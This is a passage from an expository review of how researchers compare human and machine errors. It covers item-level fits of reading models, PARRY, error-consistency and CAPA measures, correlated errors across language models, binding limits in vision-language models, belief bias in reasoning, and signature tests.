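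All these comparisons used averages over groups of words, and averages can match when the individual words do not. Suppose that people and a model read two common words and two rare ones in the following times, in thousandths of a second:

| Word | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Common word 1 | 500 | 540 |
| Common word 2 | 540 | 500 |
| *Average for common words* | *520* | *520* |
| Rare word 1 | 560 | 600 |
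| Rare word 2 | 600 | 560 |
| *Average for rare words* | *580* | *580* |

The averages match exactly, but the model puts the words within each pair in the wrong order. Its predictions account for only 15% of the variance, a standard measure of how much people's times differ from word to word. Guessing 520 or 580 based only on whether a word is common would account for 69%.

The real models had a similar problem. Spieler and Balota (1997), in *Bringing Computational Models of Word Naming Down to the Item Level*, compared the 1989 model and its 1996 successor with the times that thirty people took to read each of 2,820 words. At best, a model accounted for slightly more of the variance in reading times than the logarithm of a word's frequency in print did alone. Both models did substantially worse than a simple formula that contained no theory of reading and combined log frequency with the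 word's length and the number of similarly spelled words.

In their reply, *Evaluating Word-Reading Models at the Item Level*, Seidenberg and Plaut gave two reasons not to expect much more from the models. Reading times also depend on how people recognise letters and move their mouths, which the models weren't meant to cover, and some of the variation is noise. These are fair reasons for a model to explain less than 100% of the variation, but the simple formula predicted the same noisy times better. Balota and Spieler made a related point in *The Utility of Item-Level Analyses in Model Evaluation*, arguing that the models had several relevant variables built in, which should have given them an advantage over the simple predictors.

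Asking the same person to read the same word many times shows how much of the variation in reading times is noise. Adelman, Marquis and colleagues (2013), in *The unexplained nature of reading*, had four people read 2,820 words aloud fifty times each. They then tried to predict each person's average time for each word from 31 properties of the words, using a formula that outperforms the current models of reading. After they set aside noise and the effect of a word's first sound, about two-thirds of the variation between words remained unexplained. Noise therefore can't be the main reason the models fall short. They capture some broad influences on reading but still miss much of what makes one word slower to read than another.

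### The paranoid patient and the silent one

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a man who believed the Mafia was after him. It kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. Questions that touched on the delusion raised these scores, and high scores made the replies more hostile or evasive. Colby had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teleprinter, then asked other psychiatrists to read the transcripts and pick out the computer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance.

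Paranoia was a convenient condition to imitate because a judge who expects odd answers will tend to read PARRY's failures as symptoms. When the program fails to interpret a question, it may change the subject, as a suspicious patient may do when he thinks the question is a trap. The two replies can look the same in a transcript.

Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program imitated a psychiatrist, replied in 1974 with a joke. He announced a model of a patient so withdrawn that he never responds to anyone. The model was an electric typewriter with no computer attached, which matched the patient's behavior because it did nothing when an interviewer typed.

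Like Block's conversation machine, Weizenbaum's typewriter shows that a system can pass for a person without working like one. But it doesn't prove that PARRY was an equally poor model of a patient. Any unresponsive machine can match a silent patient. PARRY had to produce hundreds of different replies that suited the conversation, which far fewer programs could do. Colby could also use its scores for fear and anger to make testable predictions, for example that a threatening question would make the answers to later, harmless questions more hostile. The only prediction from the typewriter is continued silence, which would be wrong as soon as the patient began to recover.

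Colby came to prefer more detailed tests. He asked judges to rate the transcripts for traits such as mistrust and difficulty in understanding language, and compared PARRY with a version that chose its replies at random. The judges rated PARRY as worse than the patients at understanding language, a difference in the error pattern that the simple guessing test had not detected.

### Naming pictures in two languages

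Researchers still use types of error to support models of the mind. In *Modeling Bilingual Naming Performance Through Laterally-Connected SOMs*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2026) modeled how Spanish-English bilinguals name pictures. Their model has three maps, one for meanings and one for the sounds of each language. Each map is a 90-by-90 grid of units, and training places similar items close together. A picture activates part of the meaning map, and the activity spreads to the word maps. Within a map, nearby units strengthen one another and all units hold one another back, so the activity gradually settles on one word. If the model is still too uncertain at the step limit, it gives no answer.

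Different errors arise at different points in this process. The model may produce "cat" for a dog because the two meanings are close together, or "pig" for a fig because the words sound alike. These are plausible causes of human errors too. Prabhakaran and colleagues hope that models fitted to individual patients will eventually help choose treatments after a stroke or in dementia, where it would matter whether the fault lay in meanings or sounds. So far they have compared the model only with healthy people.

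They divided these people into four groups by first language and by the age at which they learned the second. One group had twelve members, and each of the others had between one and three, too few for a statistical test. The group of twelve had Spanish as a first language and had learned English before the age of fifteen. Some of its results on a standard test of sixty pictures were as follows:

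| Measure | Model | People | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in Spanish | 68.3% | 62.9% | No |
| Correct in English | 55.0% | 74.7% | Yes |
| Similar-sounding word, Spanish | 6.7% | 3.5% | Yes |
| Word from the same category, English | 5.0% | 4.3% | No |
| Name of a wider category, English | 1.7% | 0.7% | No |

The apparent close matches in the last two rows are based on three errors and one error by the model, respectively, on sixty pictures. One more error would have doubled the last figure. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of similarity, because a test with only twelve people will miss many real differences. The model did much worse for people who had learned their second language late. In the two simulations of these late learners, it named 2% and 15% of the pictures correctly in the second language and mostly gave no answer.

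A further difficulty is that Prabhakaran and colleagues tried eight limits on the number of steps, from 75 to 1,000, and chose 400 because it gave the best overall fit to people's accuracy and errors. With more steps, the model left fewer pictures unnamed and got more right, until its accuracy levelled off.

If people had named fewer pictures correctly, a shorter limit could have lowered the model's accuracy to match. A model with the wrong mechanism but a similar setting to adjust could have matched them just as well, so the likelihood ratio for such a match is close to 1. Similarly, a stopped clock will agree with the station clock it has just been set by, and finding out whether it works requires checking it again an hour later. Roberts and Pashler raised this problem with close fits.

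Critics had raised a similar complaint about an earlier model of picture naming, which Gary Dell and colleagues fitted in 1997 to the errors of healthy speakers and patients with brain damage. *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access* disputed the fit and argued that Dell and colleagues' claims about how people find words would not follow even if the model were accurate.

The 2026 comparison is still somewhat informative, because adjusting one setting can't make a dozen percentages match. Prabhakaran and colleagues used the same limit for every group and both languages, and the model still clearly failed to match English accuracy, so agreement wasn't guaranteed. But they looked at both the errors and the accuracy when choosing the limit, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining agreement they could have predicted.

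A better test would be to choose the limit using some people's answers and then predict other people's answers without adjusting it further. The model can also be tested on how long people hesitate, which played no part in choosing the limit. It takes more steps to settle on some words than on others, so people should hesitate longest over the pictures that take the model the most steps.

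## Do people and machines fail on the same items?

The reading networks reproduced people's average times for common and rare words but were much worse at predicting times for individual words. Many tests record only whether each answer is right or wrong. For these tests, the equivalent check is whether two systems fail on the same items. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of this, error consistency, for comparing people with image-recognition networks. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which researchers in psychology and medicine use to measure how much two raters agree.

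### Counting shared errors

Suppose two observers answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Even if they have nothing in common, they will often be right together or wrong together by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their expected agreement is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

By chance, then, both would be right on 49 questions and both wrong on nine. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that there could be:

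κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

| Both wrong | Only one wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 42 | 49 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 10 | 65 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0 | 70 | 1.00 | 1 |

Both observers have an error rate of 30% in every row, so you can't tell from the error rates which pair has almost nothing in common and which pair fails on exactly the same questions. If the two observers shared fewer than nine errors, κ would be negative.

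In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ using a model in which one observer copies some of the other's results and is otherwise right or wrong independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the proportion copied, so a κ of 0.76 is what one would expect if an observer copied 76% of the time.

With only 100 questions, κ is also very imprecise. A measured value of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.25. Klein and colleagues estimate such ranges by drawing items at random from the data, with repeats, and recalculating κ many times. They found that even 400 trials can leave a range about 0.2 wide, and they recommend at least 1,000 trials, with accuracy near 75%, because very accurate observers make few errors to compare. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 regardless of the other's errors.

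### Ten people and sixteen networks

Geirhos and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. Sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images. The images were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For the combined pictures, the shape counted as the right answer.

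In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. On the line drawings, two networks from different design families, with 18 and 121 layers, had a κ of 0.79. Agreement between people and networks was close to chance on the line drawings and mixed pictures but higher on silhouettes. On the mixed pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did, and its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

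The people were far more accurate than the networks, which limits how high κ can go. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and the networks 23%. Even if a person correctly identified every image that a network did, the two would agree on only 36% of the images. They would agree on 30% by chance, so κ could not exceed about 0.09. On the mixed pictures, the ceiling for ResNet-50 was about 0.12, and its score of 0.07 was more than half of that. The difference in accuracy is good evidence that the networks worked differently from people, but the low κ adds much less evidence than it seems to.

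Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the line-drawing data and also found that unequal accuracy explained part of the gap. They traced the networks' strong agreement with one another partly to how the experimenters had converted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into sixteen, which made the networks favour some answers. For example, two networks that answer "bird" to most drawings will both be right about the birds and wrong about nearly everything else.

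To avoid both problems, Qian and colleagues compared activity inside the systems. In each system, they found the combination of neurons or network units that best separated each pair of categories, such as cars and boats. They used this combination to score every image by how car-like or boat-like the system's response was. Decision variable correlation measures how closely two systems' scores rise and fall together from image to image, regardless of how accurate either system is.

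Two macaque monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, and 43 networks had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys. The networks that were more accurate on ImageNet resembled the monkeys less. A gap therefore remains after allowing for accuracy, but it is much smaller than one would infer from the near-zero κ. The study used only two monkeys, and they looked at the pictures without having to classify them, so it is weaker evidence about human errors.

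Klein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a larger 2021 experiment with 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, although the comparison favored people because their accuracies were similar. The gap is probably real, but the data were not enough to rank the networks reliably. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any network ranked second through tenth on this measure could belong in second place.

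### When machines are as accurate as people

The accuracy problem shrinks when machines do about as well as people. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, altered photographs in six artificial ways that networks were unlikely to have met in training. They might cover an object with stickers, for instance, or rebuild the picture from tiny tiles. Nineteen people classified 11,400 of these images. On average they got 47% right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, got 50% right on a larger sample. These totals hide some large differences:

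| Alteration | Average person correct | Gemini 1.5 Pro correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 50.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 37.0% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0% | 46.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3% | 60.9% |
| Stickers on top | 29.1% | 38.1% |
| *All six* | *47.0%* | *50.2%* |

Li and colleagues also calculated κ between people and a range of networks. Their chart shows values from about 0.15 to 0.45, though their text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. They infer that the networks use different strategies from people. But only one person saw each image, so they could not calculate κ between people for comparison. A value of 0.45 would be higher than the 0.33 between people in the 2020 experiment, although the images were different. The table is better evidence of a difference, because a person and a model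 that failed for the same reasons should find the same alterations difficult.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily answer more like people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared models' answers on silhouettes with the most common answer among ten observers, whether or not that answer was right. How often a model matched the observers did not depend on its accuracy alone.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a machine could in principle agree with people more than they agree with one another. People make occasional slips that have nothing to do with the image, which lowers the agreement between any two of them. A machine that always answered as the typical person does would make no such slips, so it would agree with each person more often than another person would. The paper also found that removing fine detail from images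 makes models behave more like people, which suggests that some of the remaining difference comes from detail that models use and people don't.

The newest comparison is *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It gave 960 questions about pictures, such as where one object is in relation to another, to people and to 20 vision-language models, which take both images and text. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, κ between one person and the majority of the others averaged 0.63. The best match between a model and a group of people was about 0.4.

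The human figure depends heavily on how people view the images. It fell to 0.37 when people saw each image for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Researchers therefore need to know which human conditions a model is supposed to match. Kang and colleagues told twelve models to answer as a person would under a given viewing condition, such as a brief glimpse. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers but came no closer to the answers people gave in those conditions.

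Some of the human errors had a cause that the models may not share. Most of the questions that people missed and strong models got right came from three sets of images, and Kang and colleagues suggest that details in the large pictures were too small to make out on the participants' screens. A larger screen might prevent those errors in people, but there is no reason to expect it to help a model.

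### Hard questions and careless slips

A κ of zero implies that two systems use different strategies only if their errors are systematic. Geirhos and colleagues draw this inference without that condition, arguing that two systems with the same strategy must make similar errors. Two pupils who both know how to subtract but lose concentration at random moments will make errors by the same mechanism but on different problems, so their κ will be close to zero. Giving each pupil the same test twice would show that the errors are random, because neither pupil's results would agree with their own earlier results any more than with the other pupil's. Low consistency counts against a shared strategy when each system repeats its own errors, their accuracies are similar and the test is long enough.

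High consistency is harder to interpret. Pupils A and B have different faults, but both get the problems that need borrowing wrong, so their κ is 1, the highest possible.

Less extreme cases can also produce a high score. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which both observers always get right, and 40 hard ones, on which each independently has a one-in-four chance of being right. Each averages 70%. On average, both are wrong on 22.5 questions and both are right on 62.5, which gives an agreement of 0.85 and a κ of 0.64. That is about as high as the agreement between a person and the majority in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, even though these two observers have in common only which questions they find hard. On the 40 hard questions alone, their expected κ is zero.

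But difficulty can be a shared cause. If a photograph cuts off a dog's head, people and networks may both misclassify it because they lack the same information. Another photograph may be hard for people because it is dark and hard for a network because the dog is on a beach. Both images add a shared error to the count, but brightening the second one would help only the people. Anyone using κ to argue for a shared cause needs to find out what makes the items hard.

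One partial remedy is to compare errors among items of similar difficulty. Kang and colleagues used this approach to test whether models' errors looked more like those of people who had time to search an image or people who only glimpsed it. They shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among questions that people had found about equally hard. The shuffling preserved the model's accuracy and its tendency to fail on hard questions, but removed any finer resemblance to people's errors.

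Fourteen of the models read the image and the question together. For nine of them, including all the strongest, the real errors resembled those of unhurried people more than the shuffled versions did, so difficulty and accuracy don't explain the whole resemblance. But the result is modest. When Kang and colleagues used a different version of κ, only four of the fourteen still most closely matched the people who had read the question first and taken their time. They say the overlap is not evidence of shared mechanisms.

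### Which wrong answer?

Pupils A and B fail on the same problems, but they often write different digits. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) therefore proposes Misclassification Agreement, which calculates κ from the two systems' answers to only the items both get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it for the same reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the items but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. Its measure, CAPA, can also account for the probability a model gives each option.

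If each of the 100 questions has four options, and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, the two observers will by chance choose the same wrong option on about eight of their 25 shared errors. The table compares that case with one in which they choose the same wrong option on 20 of them.

| Measure | Same wrong option 8 times | Same wrong option 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.76 | 0.76 |
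| CAPA | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Misclassification Agreement | −0.02 | 0.70 |

CAPA's expected agreement here is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, because two observers who are both wrong have a one-in-three chance of choosing the same option. When the wrong answers match only by chance, Misclassification Agreement falls to about zero, but CAPA stays fairly high because it also counts the questions both observers answer correctly.

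Two models that often give the same wrong answers may share an origin, much as matching mistakes in two exam scripts suggest copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 four-option questions. Two Meta models, one of which appears to be an extension of the other that can also read images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time.

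Such agreement is common even among models with no obvious connection. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time across all pairs, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for each model's company, design and size.

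Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Asked for the capital of Australia, more people will wrongly choose Sydney than Perth, whatever their reasons. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case accurate systems will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 of its language models missed. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others the models were divided. Errors in the key could explain some of the unanimous cases.

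Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They checked whether hard questions were responsible and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. This makes a common cause in the models themselves more likely, but doesn't identify it. Shared errors also matter when one model grades another's answers, because a judge that makes the same error will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

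Even identical systems don't match perfectly. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on a path-following test whose answers were sequences of eight colours. Each model mostly failed on the same images across runs, with κ between 0.64 and 0.96. But when two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence only 42% to 74% of the time. So a person who gave the same wrong sequence as one of these models half the time when both failed might be matching it about as well as it matches itself.

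Researchers less often compare the wrong answers that people and machines give. Image descriptions have no fixed options to compare, but researchers can sort the errors by type. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models make fewer errors of every type than older ones. Only one type remained significant, and it suggests that recent models sometimes base a description on different parts of the image than people do.

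*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probability that language models gave to each wrong option in multiple-choice questions with how often students chose it. The correlation was moderate, with models tending to give higher probability to the wrong options that more students chose. Test writers often design wrong options to catch known misconceptions, and a model could give such an option a high probability because it has learned the misconception or merely because the wording resembles the question. Larger models matched the students no better than smaller ones did. If the same holds on other tests, the mistakes of language models are becoming more similar to each other but not to people's.

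## What could make a machine and a person commit the same error, and how can the causes be told apart?

Counting shared errors can show that a person and a model go wrong on the same questions, but not why. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, one wrong answer can have many causes. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player has to turn over the cards that could disprove this rule: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

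The answer is D and 7, because a D without a 3 would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. People often choose D and 3 instead, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. Suppose a language model also chooses D and 3. There are at least six possible explanations:

| Explanation | How it could lead to "D and 3" | What to expect when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence of totals | The model picks two cards at random. It is wrong five times in six, which is close to people's error rate, and sometimes picks D and 3. | Hints and new puzzles affect people and the model differently, so the rates stop matching. |
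| A task that is hard for any solver | The wording is unclear, and any reader could take it to mean that D and 3 always go together. | Clearer wording helps people, the model and every other solver. |
| The same computational limit, reached independently | Working out what each card might hide takes too much capacity, so both fall back on the cards that the rule mentions. | Errors increase with the number of possibilities to keep track of, even in unfamiliar puzzles. Lightening the load helps both. |
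| A bias absorbed from human text | People often write as if "if D, then 3" also meant "if 3, then D", and the model has learned this habit. | Training on different text changes the model. A logic lesson changes people but not the model. |
| Recall of published experiments | The model has read that most people choose D and 3, and repeats it. | The match weakens on new puzzles. If the model recalls the correct answer instead, it does better on the famous puzzle than on new ones. |
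| Imitation invited by the prompt | The prompt presents the model as a volunteer in a psychology experiment, and it writes what a volunteer would probably choose. | Asking for a logician's answer changes the model's choice. |

A regulator who tests remedies on a model can rely on the results most if the task is hard for any solver or if the model and people share a limit, because the same remedy should then help both. The results are less reliable if the model absorbed a human bias from text, because a remedy that works on people, such as rest, might do nothing for the model. The causes can also combine, since people might choose the wrong card because their memory is limited, and a model might then learn the mistake from their writing.

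### Mixing up the features of objects

The best evidence for a shared limit comes from pictures of several objects. People who only glimpse a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square. The usual explanation is that the visual system uses the same resources to represent the colours and shapes of all the objects, so it has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. With enough time, people avoid the mistake by attending to each object in turn.

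*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether vision-language models have the same difficulty. Four leading models of the time could always tell whether there was a green circle among red ones, even with 50 circles. But their accuracy at finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was about 90% with five letters and fell sharply as the number grew. Similarly, people notice a lone green circle at once, but they take longer to find the green L with every added letter and make more mistakes when they have to hurry.

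Crowding alone can't explain this, because both tasks used the same range of numbers of objects. Campbell and colleagues also had the models describe pictures of 8 to 15 objects. They counted the sets of three in which one pair shared a colour and another pair shared a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixed up these features could report a yellow X. The models made more errors when a picture contained more of these sets. GPT-4v correctly named the features of every object in 85% of puzzles when all the objects were in one picture, and in 100% when each pair had its own picture.

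A bias learned from text is an unlikely cause, since people rarely write about overlooking a green L. But the comparison is between the accuracy that Campbell and colleagues measured and earlier experiments on people, which mostly measured response times. The errors also resemble only those of people in a hurry, because people make hardly any of them when they have time.

The results for counting are harder to interpret. The models counted up to about five objects well and then got much worse. People have a similar limit when they count at a glance. The models did worst when all the objects looked the same, which Campbell and colleagues attribute to interference between similar objects. However, the researchers had told the models to describe each object before giving the total, and it is easy to lose one's place in a list of identical descriptions.

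*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal workings of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The model's internal representation of a red L partly resembled those of other red letters and other Ls, as expected if it reuses the same codes for colour and shape. The model's attention weights determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the next step. When the model searched for a target, most of its attention went to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

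They then trained some copies of the model to list the position of each object before answering, and others to answer at once. Both groups did well on searches like those they had practised. But when pictures had 11 to 15 objects instead of ten or fewer, only the copies that listed positions still counted accurately, and the others' accuracy fell as low as zero. Taking objects one at a time therefore helps the models as it helps people, as we would expect if both have the same limit.

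A machine and a person can share a limit without sharing the mechanism behind it. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced binding errors in vision language models to failures of an internal scheme that indexes objects by their position (*Visual symbolic mechanisms*). A brain could keep track of objects in another way and still confuse them when they share features.

### When logic conflicts with belief

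People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. One example is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since camels also need water and aren't flowers.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and several language models. When the logic stayed the same and only the subject matter changed, both people and models judged arguments more accurately if belief and logic agreed. Both most often erred by accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

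Among problems of the same type, those that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models. The models were also less confident about problems that took people longer. These patterns would not appear if the models were just generally confused, or if their overall error rates matched people's by coincidence.

People and models made different errors on Wason's cards, although rules about realistic situations helped both. People more often chose the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models more often included a card the rule doesn't cover, like the F. The difference partly depended on how Lampinen and colleagues converted the models' probabilities into answers, and some of the models' errors looked more like people's under another scoring method.

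Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the belief effect. Models may copy people's faulty inferences from text. Or people and models may both learn to rely on plausibility because it is a useful guide when most of what they encounter is believable. Testing models on new problems doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because a model could apply a copied habit to a problem it has never seen. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data. If a model still showed the effect after training on text without belief-driven mistakes, copying could not be the whole explanation.

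The best recent models seem to have lost most of this bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 arguments to 14 models. The strongest models were less than two percentage points more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. For a weaker model, the gap was 46.9 points.

That large gap may have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable, which left the test unbalanced. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where belief and logic agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A model that called every argument invalid would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and so would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points.

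### Do hard tasks force similar solutions?

Some researchers expect people and language models to resemble each other more generally, because both have mastered language. If a task is hard enough, few kinds of system can do it, so those that succeed are likely to have something in common. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend this expectation against critics of their earlier article in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They point to parallels between vision networks and the brain's visual system, and to experiments on language models' internal states that suggest the models represent the nested structure of sentences.

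One critic, Resnik, asks readers to imagine aliens who have learned to produce language by reading everything ever written. He sees no reason to expect their inner workings to match a human's. He also thinks the argument from difficulty suits language badly, because language breaks down into very different subproblems. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. Two other critics, Nair and Phillips, accept that language models are useful for estimating how difficult a sentence is, but say this does not explain the mental steps people use to understand it.

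Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process grammar, meaning and context together more than Resnik allows. They concede that convergence is possible but may not happen. Still, they think a dolphin scientist would learn a lot from studying a shark, even if the two turned out to work differently.

They are probably right, but that wouldn't justify using a shark in place of a dolphin. A weak electric current in the sand could fool the shark but not a dolphin that relies on echoes. The difficulty of a task can explain why two systems might succeed in similar ways, but their errors may come from the parts of the solution that the task leaves open, where there is no reason to expect the systems to match.

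*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, wrote more about sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have" than about ordinary sentences. Sentences like that one sound fine until one tries to work out what they mean, so the extra writing resembles human difficulty. But the model also commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), and sometimes about 3,000, on the ordinary sentences, which people don't need to deliberate over.

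### Patterns that only one explanation predicts

In 2022 Alex Taylor and colleagues recommended signature tests for comparing people, animals and machines. A signature test checks a system for a pattern of errors or limits that one proposed mechanism predicts and its rivals do not, rather than checking only whether the system solves a problem. For example, an animal that estimates amounts roughly should find it easier to tell 8 from 16 than 14 from 16, while for an animal that counts, the two comparisons should be more nearly equal in difficulty. The search for a green L is a signature test for interference between shared features.

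A signature test, like a likelihood ratio, covers only the explanations that somebody has thought of. Language models present an additional problem because, unlike crows, they may have been trained on many descriptions of the human signature and could reproduce it from those. The evidence is therefore stronger when the pattern is new or when people seldom write about it.

Another approach is to design a test in which two possible causes would lead to different answers. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this with their mixed pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. Ordinary photographs could not have revealed this difference, because a normal cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. The researchers then trained the same kind of network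 on photographs redone in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor clue. This network chose the shape about 81% of the time, so the preference for texture had come largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that researchers should rely less on benchmark scores and more on experiments that separate visual features. A benchmark typically measures how well a network predicts people's responses to a large collection of images. Those images differ in many ways at once, so a network may predict the responses well by using a feature that merely tends to accompany the one people use. If texture and shape usually go together, a network that uses texture can look like a good model of people who use shape. An experiment that varies texture and shape independently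 can reveal the difference.

The drawback is that a cat with elephant skin is an unusual picture, and systems may process it differently from ordinary ones. Even a perfect match would show only that people and a network rely on the same information. For example, the retrained network might recognise a cat from short pieces of its outline, while people use the arrangement of the whole body. Breaking up the outline and rearranging its pieces would then reduce people's accuracy more than the network's.

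### Tracing a bias back through training

Pretraining is a language model's initial training on text, and finetuning is its further training to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage produces human-like biases by swapping the instruction data between two models, OLMo and T5. They finetuned each pretrained model on each set of instructions three times, with different random settings, which gave twelve models.

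They then measured 32 biases, including the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The models' bias patterns grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction data, but the groups overlapped a lot. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well-separated groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Publicly available versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same tendency.

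Finetuning still mattered. Before it, OLMo and T5 had little belief bias when judging valid arguments, scoring 0.04 and −0.03. After their original finetuning, T5 had a strong human-like bias (0.50), while OLMo had a bias in the opposite direction (−0.32). Most of the swapped versions kept the direction associated with their pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that finetuning brings out.

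OLMo's reversed bias is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply absorb human biases from text, because human text should not teach a model the opposite of what people do. Tracing a bias to pretraining does not identify its cause either. Pretraining text contains both everyday human reasoning and reports of psychology experiments, and pretraining also shapes the network's computational limits. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining text may come from the networks themselves. Separating these possible causes would require pretraining the same network on different texts, which is expensive.

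### Taking away the supposed cause

If two systems err for the same reason, removing that reason should help both. People do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for AI models and compared direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. These were some of the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

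| Task | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Picking out a face seen earlier | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the obvious rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
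| Judging how much water a tilted cup needs | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choosing the best of four flats when it is clearly the best | 80% correct | 87% correct |

Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o and most of the other models worse at the first three tasks. Its effects on models were mixed on the last three, where deliberation also hurts people.

The vehicle task provides the most detailed parallel. An obvious rule gave the correct label for eight of the ten vehicles, but each vehicle also had its own licence plate, so one could memorise the label for each plate instead. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule, which slows their learning. GPT-4o usually learned all ten labels by the second or third round when it answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, it stalled at about eight, the number that the rule covers. Firm instructions to match the licence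 plates removed the disadvantage of step-by-step reasoning. The model's errors had the pattern that the explanation for people predicts, as a signature test requires.

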